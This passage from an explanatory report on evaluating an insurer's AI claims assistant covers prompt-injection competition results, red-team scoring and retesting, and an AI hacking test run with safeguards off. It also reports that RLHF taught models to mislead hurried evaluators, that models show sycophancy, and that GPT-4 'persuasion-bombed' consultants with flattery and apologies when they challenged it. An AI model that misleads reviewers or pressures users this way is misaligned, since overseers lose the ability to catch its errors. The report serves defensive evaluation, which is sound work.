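The success rates per attempt are almost the same, but this doesn't show that security stayed the same, because the second competition used different models, allowed only the more effective route and set a harder goal. Its participants could also see the agent's conversation and the exact action they had to cause, which a real attacker usually can't. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for attacks with a single message. An attacker who can continue the conversation might do better.

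Models differed widely, with attacks succeeding 0.5 percent of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5 percent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models weren't reliably safer. Scores on a difficult science test correlated only weakly with attack success, and the correlation was not statistically significant.

The results for Opus also show that real attacks can depart far from the independence assumption. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against it across 37 settings, an average of roughly 324 per setting. If each attempt had a 0.5 percent chance of success, they would have succeeded in about 30 settings, but they succeeded in 13. This comparison is rough because participants didn't spread their attempts evenly. Some settings were apparently much easier to attack than others, so the insurer can't apply the average success rate to its own assistant.

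Attackers could also reuse what worked. When the researchers repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. They kept 44 of the attacks that beat Opus, and these succeeded between 44 and 81 percent of the time on the other models. Skill was also unevenly distributed. The researchers identified five attack templates that worked across several settings with small changes, and four of them each came from a single person. If one of those people had not taken part, the models might have looked noticeably more secure.

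All these models are now old. The same set of repeated attacks succeeded 16 percent of the time against Gemini 3 Pro and 45 percent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But resisting old attacks doesn't establish how well a model will resist new ones. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, advises evaluators to adapt their attacks as systems change.

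Dziemian and colleagues conclude that better models aren't enough and recommend designs that limit what an agent can do after reading untrusted material. The insurer could let one component read invoices and fill in only the amount, date and repairer's name, without being able to open a payment request. Since a successful attack may leave no sign in the assistant's reply, the adjuster should see the original invoice and a list of the actions the assistant took.

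### Scoring, reporting, fixing and retesting

A severity score should reflect the damage a failure could do, who could cause it, how easily they could repeat it and whether anyone would notice. The insurer might rate as critical any method that lets an outsider move money or read another customer's file, and block release until the vendor fixes it. A rude reply that took a specialist two hours to provoke could wait. The team should agree on these levels before testing, and score each finding before anyone discusses the cost of fixing it.

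Each report needs enough detail for someone else to repeat the failure, including the exact input, the system version, and how many tries succeeded. "It worked 7 times out of 20" is much more useful than "it worked". It should also list what access the testers had and which safeguards were on.

AISI's December 2026 test of an OpenAI model shows why those settings matter. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network in all 12 runs, without human help. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. But no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that the testers had disabled the model's safeguards, so the results don't reflect its performance in public use.

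The 12 successes in 12 runs don't show that any OpenAI customer could now break into any company, because they were achieved under the listed conditions. Those conditions aren't a reason to dismiss the result, since the test was meant to measure what the model can do when nothing holds it back. With only 12 runs, the true success rate under those conditions could be as low as 78 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

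At the insurer, the equivalent setting is the adjuster's approval. If testers leave that step out and the assistant opens nine false payment requests, they will know that it was fooled nine times but not how many of those claims the insurer would have paid.

Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and the product teams fix them. A good fix removes the cause or limits the damage. For the video product, developers updated the faulty component and moved it to an isolated environment, so a similar flaw would do less harm. Blocking the exact words a tester used is a much weaker fix, because the next attacker will use different words.

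A retest should include the original attack, new variations written by someone who knows how the fix works, and a sample of ordinary claims. The ordinary claims are needed because a filter that stops forged invoices may also reject genuine ones with unusual layouts. OpenAI keeps the jailbreaks that testers have found and runs them on new models. The insurer should keep a similar collection and run it whenever the vendor changes the assistant.

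Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair to make attacks cost more than they are worth, though they don't expect the work ever to be complete. Few fraudsters would spend a week of expert work on a single false claim that pays $2,000, but many would if the resulting document worked 100 times. The insurer should therefore focus on whether an attack can be reused, and limit how much money the assistant can request before someone reviews the pattern of requests.

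### When managers want the defence to win

A well-planned exercise can still fail if the organisation doesn't want to hear the results. In Ren, Cheon and Li's study, 11 interviewees said red teaming began only after developers had built the software, and four said it began just before public release. At that point, a serious finding means delay and expensive changes.

One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the testers should "let the blue team win", meaning the defenders. Another tester's team got into the back end of a weather prediction system and paused the sensors that supplied the AI with data. The defenders had no way to fix the flaw, and managers were furious and ordered the testers to stop. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers on the defending side.

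Managers can also avoid bad news by keeping the test narrow. One expert received an official list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat them. This test may satisfy a regulator, but it would miss a harmful reply that contains none of the listed terms. An engineer at an online shop said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, because regulators would go after the worst.

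Few of the testers used any research on the people they were supposed to protect. When the researchers asked who those people were, the testers gave vague answers, ranging from teenagers to "only consumers". One company recruited aggressive users as testers, which helps find attacks but does not help in understanding a frightened customer.

The study is small and recruited some participants through other participants' contacts. Five were university researchers, more than half had less than a year's experience, and nobody checked their accounts with their managers. The study can't show how common these problems are, in China or elsewhere. But the pressure comes from launch dates and the cost of late changes, and the insurer faces both. The insurer should start attacking the design while the vendor can still change it cheaply, and have the testers report to someone who isn't responsible for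 the launch date.

### The charge of "security theater"

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed examples from industry and the research literature and found important questions unsettled, including what red teaming means and what role it can play in regulation. They argue that presenting it as a cure for every possible risk comes close to security theatre, a measure that makes people feel safer without making them much safer. They accept that companies may use red teaming effectively internally. But outsiders can't distinguish that from a token effort, so Feffer and colleagues propose a set of questions to guide future exercises.

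Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge this scepticism and reply with examples from their own work. Their testers look for new kinds of harm that existing benchmarks don't cover, and the flaw in the video product led to a repair. These examples are good evidence that red teaming can be useful, but weaker evidence that it usually is, because Microsoft chose which cases to publish and didn't report how many findings led to fixes or how its products compared with similar ones that nobody had red-teamed.

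Chouldechova and colleagues view red teaming as an existence proof, which provides another reply to the charge of theatre. If a tester gets the assistant to reveal a stranger's address, the flaw is real, however badly the company organised the exercise. The charge therefore applies mainly to exercises that find no flaws, and to companies that announce they have red-teamed a product without saying what they found. The Chinese interviews make the charge more plausible, since a team told to let the defenders win can easily find none.

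The insurer will face this problem when its vendor says the assistant has passed a red-team exercise. It should ask what access and how much time the testers had, what their most serious findings were, and what changed as a result. A vendor that describes three serious failures and demonstrates the fixes has provided better evidence than one that reports no failures.

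## How fluent answers sway the people who review them

When the vendor demonstrates the claims assistant, the insurer's managers will read perhaps ten replies and judge the whole system by them. The replies will be polite, grammatical and well organised whether or not they are correct. People tend to think easily read, well-phrased text is more accurate or competent than it is. This fluency effect can distort any step where someone reads the assistant's output, from marking test answers to approving payment requests.

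### Why well-written text seems true

Readers often treat ease of reading as a sign that a text is true. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) draws on research showing that such shortcuts can work well where ease and truth go together. Before language models, good writing was also a reasonable sign of competence, because producing it usually took education and editing.

Suppose half of the repairers who send reports to the insurer are careful. Of the careful ones, 80 percent write clearly, compared with 20 percent of the careless ones. A clear report then has an 80 percent chance of coming from a careful repairer. If every repairer starts using a chatbot and all the reports become clear, that chance falls to 50 percent, and an adjuster who still trusts clear reports is relying on a sign that no longer separates careful repairers from careless ones.

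Developers commonly have people rate a model's replies, then train the model to produce more replies like the highly rated ones. If the raters can't tell a correct answer from one that only looks correct, the training rewards both. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) reported that this training made models better at convincing evaluators who were short of time, but no better at the tasks.

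Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that training on human approval can encourage sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that the methods that made AI more persuasive also made it less accurate. Political persuasion is very different from explaining a policy on burst pipes, so we can't use this result to predict how accurate a claims assistant will be. But it means a more convincing version of the assistant isn't necessarily more accurate.

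Zhang and colleagues also asked 81 people to judge summaries, some true and some fabricated. With no extra information to help them, participants gave the fabricated summaries an average score of 6.28 and the true ones 5.78, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.43). The researchers call this a "Fluency Trap", but both kinds of summary were fluent, so the experiment doesn't show that good writing was the reason readers failed to tell them apart. A direct test would give some people a claim in smooth prose and others the same claim in clumsy prose. The main recent experiments on AI answers instead vary features such as length, explanations and labels.

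### The calibration gap

A manager can misjudge an assistant by overestimating how often it is right or by failing to notice which answers are wrong. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured both in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). A language model assigns a probability to each answer it might give. Researchers can read that probability as the model's confidence, but users normally don't see it. The calibration gap is the difference between how accurate people think a model is and how accurate its confidence suggests it is.

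To measure it, Steyvers and colleagues grouped answers by confidence and compared the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right:

calibration error = Σ (nₘ / N) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

Here *nₘ* is the number of answers in group *m*, and *N* is the total. Suppose a manager reads 50 of the assistant's answers and feels 95 percent sure that each of 40 is right and 60 percent sure about each of the other ten. If 32 of the 40 are right (80 percent) and six of the ten are right (60 percent), the manager's calibration error is 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 0, or 12 points.

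In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 answers from one of three models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o), each with the model's usual explanation. They estimated the chance that each answer was right. For all three models, people's calibration error was much larger than the model's own. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people were overconfident.

People were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers paired right answers with wrong ones and calculated how often the right one had received higher confidence. Guessing would score 50 percent. The participants scored 59 or 60 percent, and the models' own confidence scored 75 to 78 percent. The models therefore held useful information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations conveyed little of it.

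The overconfidence may partly reflect how the researchers chose the questions. They included many on which the models had low confidence, so the models got only 50 to 63 percent right. A participant who expected a chatbot to do better than that might have been correct about ordinary questions. The choice of questions doesn't explain why participants had so much trouble telling the right answers from the wrong ones.

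A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length and wording of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while a third kind gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54 percent on this with long explanations and 57 percent with only the answer and the phrase. People were less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure", so an assistant that used such phrases only when its confidence was low would give reviewers some help.

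### Explanations, sources and reasoning traces

An explanation could help a reviewer spot a bad argument, or it could make a bad answer more convincing. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 US adults eight hard factual questions each, with answers from a fictional AI system. Half the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither.

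Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested reasoning traces, the working text that some models produce before an answer. They recruited 125 high-school graduates, 25 per condition. Each participant judged eight answers to difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

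| Questions | What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General facts | Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| General facts | Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| General facts | Sources | 73% | 68% |
| General facts | Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |
| Exam problems | Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| Exam problems | Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% |
| Exam problems | Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% |
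| Exam problems | Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Exam problems | Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

In the experiment on general facts, explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Participants also rated how well each reply justified its answer, on a scale of 1 to 7. When replies included explanations but no sources, right answers scored 5.52 and wrong ones scored 5.51. Without explanations, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong.

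Sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers by ten points, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. Some who did click noticed that a source contradicted the answer and changed their minds. These sources were real and relevant, so a system that cites irrelevant pages might gain credibility without helping people reject wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues checked 200 AI answers automatically and found that the amount of matching evidence online was no better than chance at separating true answers from false ones.

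People often accepted wrong answers even when the explanations contradicted them. One reply stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. People accepted wrong answers with contradictions like this 70 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent when the explanations were consistent. The contradictions arose naturally and came from only three questions, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap.

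In a study by Palod and colleagues, showing people reasoning traces raised their acceptance of right answers from 60 to 75 percent and left their acceptance of wrong ones at 54 percent. False trust, which the study defines as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, fell from 47 to 42 percent. These results are milder than the study's conclusion that traces are "persuasive but not informative". A one-sided argument for the answer fits that conclusion better, since it raised acceptance of wrong answers by four points, but it raised acceptance of right ones by more.

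Showing reviewers arguments for and against an answer gave the best result on wrong answers, seven percentage points lower than showing no explanation. With about 100 judgements of wrong answers in each condition, the margin of error on that difference is about 14 points either way. The difference could therefore be due to chance, and the next experiment should be much larger.

The participants' opinions of the traces are a stronger sign of persuasion. When they found a trace helpful, they judged the answer correct 87 percent of the time, but their judgements were right only 56 percent of the time. When they found it unhelpful, the figures were 36 percent and 67 percent. Participants' sense that a trace had helped was therefore a poor guide to whether they had judged the answer accurately.

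These results mean different things for users and reviewers. Suppose an assistant is right 95 percent of the time and people respond to its answers as they did in the experiment on general facts. Adding explanations would raise the share of correct judgements from 65 to 75 percent, because people would accept more of the right answers. But a reviewer's job is to find the 5 percent of answers that are wrong, and explanations would make the reviewer slightly worse at it. Even if customers say the assistant's explanations are useful, the insurer shouldn't assume the explanations also help its adjusters catch mistakes.

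### Inaccurate medical answers

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested medical answers that could do harm in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), later published in *NEJM AI*. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians rated the AI answers, and the researchers classed 56 percent as high accuracy and 44 percent as low. About 300 members of the public then took part in three experiments, each judging ten answers.

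In one experiment, participants judged answers without knowing who had written them. They considered 81 percent of the doctors' answers valid, 87 percent of the low-accuracy AI answers and 95 percent of the high-accuracy ones. Their average trust ratings, on a five-point scale, were 3.85, 4.06 and 4.26 respectively. The low-accuracy answers didn't differ significantly from the doctors' on either measure, and participants were about equally willing to follow the advice in both. In another experiment, participants identified the author correctly about half the time, which is no better than guessing.

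"Low accuracy" didn't always mean wrong, which makes the comparison less alarming. If one physician said "yes" when asked whether an answer was accurate and the other three said "maybe", the researchers counted it as low accuracy. Hedrih (2025), in *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice*, also points out that doctors on the forum tend to be volunteers, so they may have aimed to be useful rather than thorough. Some of their answers contain typing errors and broken sentences. Still, participants rated the low-accuracy answers almost as highly as the high-accuracy ones, and a patient could act on either.

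It isn't clear that fluency caused this. The AI and doctors' answers didn't differ significantly in length, emotional tone or a standard readability score. But participants found the AI answers easier to understand, rating even the low-accuracy ones 4.48 out of 5, compared with 3.97 for the doctors' answers. A readability formula counts syllables and words per sentence, so a muddled explanation can still score well. Participants' ratings are probably closer to what psychologists mean by fluency, so a fluency effect is plausible here.

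### Reviewers who are looking for errors

Members of the public may not read answers as critically as someone whose job is to check them. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 24 working professionals $70 an hour to judge 15 AI answers to questions from a test of critical thinking. The participants came from fields such as finance, consulting and healthcare. In seven of the answers, the researchers left the reasoning intact but planted an error in the conclusion.

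Reviewers had an estimated 25 percent chance of catching an error in a short answer, 54 percent in a medium one and 31 percent in a long one. The 95 percent confidence intervals were wide, at 13 to 42, 36 to 71 and 17 to 49 percent. Only seven answers were wrong, two or three at each length, so the errors in the medium ones may simply have been more obvious. The result is too weak to justify asking a vendor for medium-length replies. The low overall detection rate is more worrying, since the reviewers were professionals whose task was to judge whether each answer was correct.

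In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) studied how evaluators miss plausible errors. Three researchers evaluated answers from four chatbots over three rounds, without knowing which chatbot had written each one. They gave credit for length and for the number of references, even when the references were irrelevant or didn't work. Gemini used 1,551 words to answer a question about bus passengers' rights, while another chatbot used 386. The longer answer didn't give better information, but the evaluators didn't consistently object.

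In the third round, the evaluators had to report errors. One question was about the changes introduced by a nonexistent UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini's reply correctly stated that there was no such charter, then listed changes anyway. None of the evaluators reported the problem, and all of them were members of the research team who knew the study's purpose.

The study had only three evaluators and no comparison group, so it can't establish how often other people would make these mistakes. But the insurer's adjusters could easily make them too. The evaluators were supposed to score qualities such as correctness, depth and relevance separately, but they often confused these qualities and gave scores that seemed to reflect a general impression. If an adjuster does the same, a long, courteous reply could get a high mark for correctness because it is thorough.

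### Questioning the model at work

A reviewer who doubts an answer may ask the model to justify it. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who used GPT-4 to analyse a fictional company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers recorded 4,339 prompts, about 60 per person, many of which asked GPT-4 to clarify or defend its suggestions.

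GPT-4's replies tended to defend the original recommendation more strongly as the consultants pushed back. At first the replies added statistics and other supporting information. After further challenges, they included apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but still supported the same conclusion. If the consultants persisted, the replies combined more kinds of argument, including claims about credibility and appeals to partnership. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing" and argue that it undermines the usual advice to keep a person involved.

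Downes, an education writer, objects that the study used the 2023 version of GPT-4 and that the business problem may not have had a correct answer. Both points are fair, because newer models may respond differently, and if the recommendation was reasonable, it made sense to defend it with more evidence. The researchers also classified what GPT-4 wrote rather than measuring how many consultants it persuaded to accept something false.

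The study still gives the insurer a reason not to treat questioning the assistant as a check on its answers. Suppose an adjuster questions whether the policy covers a slow leak, and the assistant gives three more reasons why it does. If it would have given equally confident reasons for a wrong answer, those reasons don't help the adjuster tell whether this one is right. A model that changes its answer whenever someone objects creates the same problem, because it will abandon right answers as well as wrong ones. With either kind of model, the adjuster needs to read the policy to check the answer.

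Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), which uses "fluency" to mean skill at using AI, analysed ordinary use of Claude in 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. In about 12 percent of them, Claude produced something such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool. People gave more detailed instructions in these conversations but challenged the results less often. They were 5.2 percentage points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question the reasoning.

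These differences could mean that people become less careful when a result looks finished. Anthropic also suggests that factual accuracy may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing a web page, and that people may test code or show a document to a colleague outside the conversation. The data can't separate these explanations, and the differences are only a few points, so they offer modest support for a fluency effect at work. They are more useful as a reason to find out what the insurer's own staff do with a claims summary that looks finished.

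### When an "AI" label lowers trust

There is good evidence that people trust some text less when they know it came from AI. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI label made news headlines seem less accurate, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. In Shekar and colleagues' study, physicians who knew which medical answers came from AI rated them lower than doctors' answers for accuracy, strength and completeness. Physicians who didn't know the source found no significant difference. Only three physicians knew the source and six didn't, and nobody was in both groups, so part of this result may be due to some physicians rating more strictly than others.

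The public reacted less in the third experiment on medical answers, where the researchers randomly told participants that the answers came from a doctor, AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. The labels generally had little effect, but people trusted the high-accuracy AI answers more when they believed a doctor had written them.

People who seem to distrust AI may sometimes just be placing extra trust in other people. In *Label Over Logic* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 people rated the logic of 32 news comments on a five-point scale. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that a practice must be right because it is traditional. The fallacious comments scored 2.40 without a label and 2.53 with an "AI" label, but 3.35 with a "human" label and 3.37 when the label credited a human with AI assistance. Labels did not significantly change the scores of the sound comments.

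That finding suggests a manager at the insurer may be less likely to notice a bad argument in a coverage decision written by the assistant if it arrives under an adjuster's name. The participants were judging strangers' comments, not colleagues' work, so the size of the effect could be quite different. Even so, a label such as "prepared by an adjuster with AI assistance" may reassure people more than the amount of human checking justifies.

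In their review of earlier research, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues note that people frequently penalise AI in creative work and news. In decision-making, people may rely on AI or even prefer it, especially when they think it is more capable than a person. An authorship label should therefore matter most when someone is choosing between human and AI work, values personal authorship, or decides how much to trust a text before reading it closely. Fluency should matter more than the label when readers already know the text comes from AI and must decide which parts are right.

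The managers at a vendor's demonstration are in the second situation. Every reply has the same label, so the label can't help them identify the wrong ones and may only make them more suspicious of every reply. Suppose the assistant drafts 100 replies, of which five are wrong, and an "AI" label makes reviewers reject an extra 10 percent of both the right and the wrong ones. Over two such batches, they would on average reject 19 more good replies and catch one more wrong one.

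General warnings may be similarly limited. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which warning people that AI makes mistakes reduced their trust in the system overall but not their reliance on particular misleading articles. A manager could agree that chatbots make things up and still accept an invented policy clause later in the same meeting.

### Demonstrations and sample outputs

None of these experiments tested a committee deciding whether to approve an AI system. In most of them, individuals judged single answers to questions they knew little about, with little at stake. The managers have more reason to be careful, know more about insurance and can discuss what they see. But they have to judge a whole system from a few examples, often in front of the people who want to sell it.

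Managers who don't know the correct answer seem likely to struggle to tell right answers from wrong ones too. They will often be in this position, since a chief executive, for example, is unlikely to remember how each policy treats gradual water damage. Expertise probably helps, but only on questions the expert can answer without the assistant. In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw only the AI's answer judged 80 percent of cases correctly when they had said they already knew the solution, and 47 percent when they had said they didn't know how to solve the problem. Relatively few judgements came from people who said they knew the solution, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

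Having several people in the room may help less than it seems to. Suppose a demonstration includes one wrong answer, and each of five managers has an 83 percent chance of accepting it, the rate for explained answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment. If the managers judged independently, there would be a 61 percent chance (1 − 0.83⁵) that at least one noticed the mistake. But the same confident wording could mislead all five, and a manager with doubts might not raise them in front of an enthusiastic boss. Discussion could also help, for example if the head of claims explained the mistake to the others. These experiments don't show which effect would be larger.

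They also leave open whether people who place too much trust in individual answers also place too much trust in the system as a whole. A committee might enjoy a demonstration and still insist on seeing test results. Or it might remember the excellent replies and dismiss a failed test as a technicality. An experiment could test this by showing different committees the same error rate, after first showing some of them polished sample replies and others plain ones.

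Most of the models in these studies are old, and current models make fewer mistakes on questions like these. Trusting their answers is therefore more reasonable on average, but there is little reason to think that people will find the remaining mistakes easier to spot, because a newer model's wrong answers can be at least as well written as an older model's.

Even perfect reviewers couldn't estimate an error rate from a short demonstration or a vibe check. Ten right answers to random questions would still allow a true error rate of up to 26 percent, and the vendor has probably chosen and rehearsed its questions. A mistake in a demonstration is more informative than a right answer, because the vendor had good reason to avoid it. If the assistant promises flood cover that the customer doesn't have, the managers should ask why before watching the next example.

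## Designing a human review that catches errors

Good writing can mislead an adjuster checking drafts as easily as a manager watching a demonstration. Telling adjusters to be careful probably won't fix this. *A Forensic Science-Based Model* (2025), a paper on mental health experts who give evidence in legal cases, argues that self-awareness isn't enough to remove an expert's bias. It recommends external procedures, such as controlling the order in which the expert sees information. The insurer can organise its adjusters' work similarly, although the evidence for most methods is modest and some have backfired.

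### Scoring accuracy before style

Reviewers should decide whether a reply is right before anyone scores how it reads. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* describes a study in which 49 health professionals evaluated 20 replies to patients' messages, half from GPT-3.5 and half from doctors. They scored accuracy, relevance, readability and empathy separately. GPT's replies scored significantly higher on readability and empathy, but not on accuracy or relevance. A single overall score could have made GPT's advice look better than the doctors' just because it was more readable and empathetic.

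The study had no comparison group giving overall scores, so it can't show that separate scales make people judge accuracy better. The three evaluators in the previous section had separate scales and still gave long answers credit for correctness. It seems safer to separate the jobs too. An adjuster can mark each reply right or wrong against the policy, and someone from customer service can then score the tone of the replies that passed.

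### Checking one claim at a time

A reply about a burst pipe might say that the policy covers the damage, that the customer pays the first $250, and that they have 30 days to report the loss. An adjuster who reads the reply as a whole may feel that it is about right. Requiring the adjuster to find the policy clause behind each statement means they have to look up the $250 before approving it.

In *CQA-Eval* (2025), experts agreed more about the correctness of medical answers when they rated them in detail. Agreement was 0.74 for coarse ratings and 0.88 to 0.90 for detailed ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *LongEval* (2023) had found a similar effect in ratings of long summaries. Greater agreement suggests that the reviewers were at least judging the same thing, though it doesn't prove that their ratings were more accurate.

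*CQA-Eval* found that checking only part of each answer in detail gave comparable results at half the cost. The insurer could use that shortcut to compare two vendors, but not to approve a payment, because a mistake might be in the part nobody checked.

The source also has to be easy to reach. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI only when checking took less effort than doing the task. The adjuster's screen should therefore open the policy at the relevant clause so that the adjuster doesn't have to search 60 pages.

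Many of the errors that remain will be small. For *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts checked 100 claims that an automated verifier had accepted, without seeing its verdicts. Five were wrong, but none was an outright invention. Two gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170. Claims that a second automated judge had disputed were wrong 27.3 percent of the time, compared with 2.2 percent for the others. These percentages imply only 11 disputed claims, so the size of the gap is very uncertain, but it is still sensible for reviewers to check disputed claims first.

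An AI system can also cite a real number that refers to something else. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined this error in papers written by AI research agents. Its human annotators agreed closely on which claims they could trace to the right source, while an AI checker, Claude Opus 5.5, accepted 19 of the 53 claims that weren't traceable. In the burst-pipe reply, the $250 might appear in the policy as the customer's share of a theft claim. The adjuster has to confirm both that the number is in the policy and that the clause applies to water damage.

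Claim-by-claim checking can't find anything the reply should have said but didn't. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot for this reason. Adjusters therefore also need a short list of what a reply to each kind of insurance claim must contain.

### Hiding who wrote the reply

Labels can change how people judge the same text, as the previous section described. If the insurer is comparing two vendors, or comparing the assistant with its own staff, someone outside the review should remove names and logos, put every reply in the same layout, shuffle the replies and keep a record of where each one came from.

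In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) used blind grading in a trial of AI-assisted diagnosis. Two physicians graded each response without knowing whether it came from a clinician or an AI system. Their scores agreed very closely, but this may be partly because they had to reconcile any scores more than two points apart on a 19-point scale.

Reviewers can sometimes still tell from the style whether a person or an AI wrote a reply. In the study of patients' messages, the professionals correctly identified 73 percent of GPT's replies but only 50 percent of the doctors', so part of their success with GPT's replies came from guessing "AI" often. The insurer can ask its adjusters to guess the source after they finish scoring, and treat the comparison with more caution if they guess well.

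None of this shows that blind reviewers catch more errors. Blinding keeps prejudice about the author from affecting a comparison, but it doesn't help reviewers notice a wrong answer that reads well.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

People who see an AI system's answer first may stick too closely to it, which is called anchoring. In answer-first review, reviewers record their own answer before they see the AI's. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's findings along with the X-ray, and eight had to make a provisional diagnosis first.

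The answer-first group agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. On the findings that radiologists seldom dispute, the results were:

| | AI shown at the start | Answer first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

These differences are small enough to be chance. If they were real and the insurer's assistant was right 95 percent of the time, adjusters doing 1,000 answer-first reviews would catch two more of the 50 wrong answers but needlessly correct 19 more of the 950 right ones. That trade is worthwhile only where a missed error does far more harm than a needless correction, as with a false promise of flood cover.

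Recording a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's findings took the radiologists no longer, which surprised the researchers. It also made the radiologists reluctant to change their minds. They changed only 70 of 10,560 provisional diagnoses after seeing the AI's findings, although the AI was more accurate than they were.

Everett and colleagues randomly assigned 70 physicians to consult a customised GPT-4 either before or after forming their own view. Those who consulted it before scored 85 percent overall and those who consulted it after scored 82 percent, not a significant difference. Both groups beat the 75 percent that physicians achieved with conventional resources. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher. Because the AI performed well on these cases, the trial is better evidence of how physicians use sound advice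 than of how they catch bad advice.

Physicians in the trial's answer-first group pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the AI's analysis, which was meant to be independent, seemed to follow them. The insurer should therefore keep the adjuster's answer out of anything the assistant reads.

Answer-first review is one of several "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt people before they accept a suggestion. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which such methods reduced laypeople's overreliance more than explanations did. Participants gave their lowest ratings to the methods that reduced overreliance most.

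Ashktorab and colleagues then tried three forcing methods on 34 people who were correcting AI-written answers to employees' questions, a task close to what the insurer's adjusters will do. The methods improved the answers overall but didn't significantly reduce the harm from statements the AI had made up. Some people wrote a correct answer and then added the AI's conflicting one at the end. *AI Watchdog* also cites a study in which three forcing methods didn't reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

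Results from online participants may also exaggerate how easily experts follow bad advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online participants were given the same teaching decisions to make, with AI labels to help them. When the label was wrong, the tutors did better, but they still made the wrong decision 66 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the online participants.

The insurer could reserve answer-first review for expensive claims, where an adjuster would record a decision and the clause that supports it before opening the assistant's draft. If the draft conflicted with the decision, the adjuster would have to choose one and cite the clause again, which should prevent contradictory replies. Requiring this for every draft might wear adjusters out. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that forcing methods have been linked to "alert fatigue" among physicians.

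### Showing both sides

Showing people arguments for and against an answer looked promising in the earlier experiment on exam problems, but the evidence was weak and the participants were high-school graduates. The closest test with professionals is Everett and colleagues' trial, in which the AI summarised where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, and criticised both views. Both groups in the trial could get this summary, so its effect can't be isolated.

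For a disputed claim, the insurer could show the adjuster the clause that most strongly supports cover next to the exclusion most likely to rule it out. This is easy to try, and the insurer can use the seeded errors described below to measure whether it helps.

### Comparing actions and data

An adjuster can check a payment request without reading the assistant's prose. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, recommend removing the narrative when evaluating AI agents in social simulations and judging their recorded actions instead. They would also have software enforce rules such as balanced budgets, regardless of what an agent reports. They don't test these safeguards, and social simulation is very different from insurance, but the idea suits claims work well.

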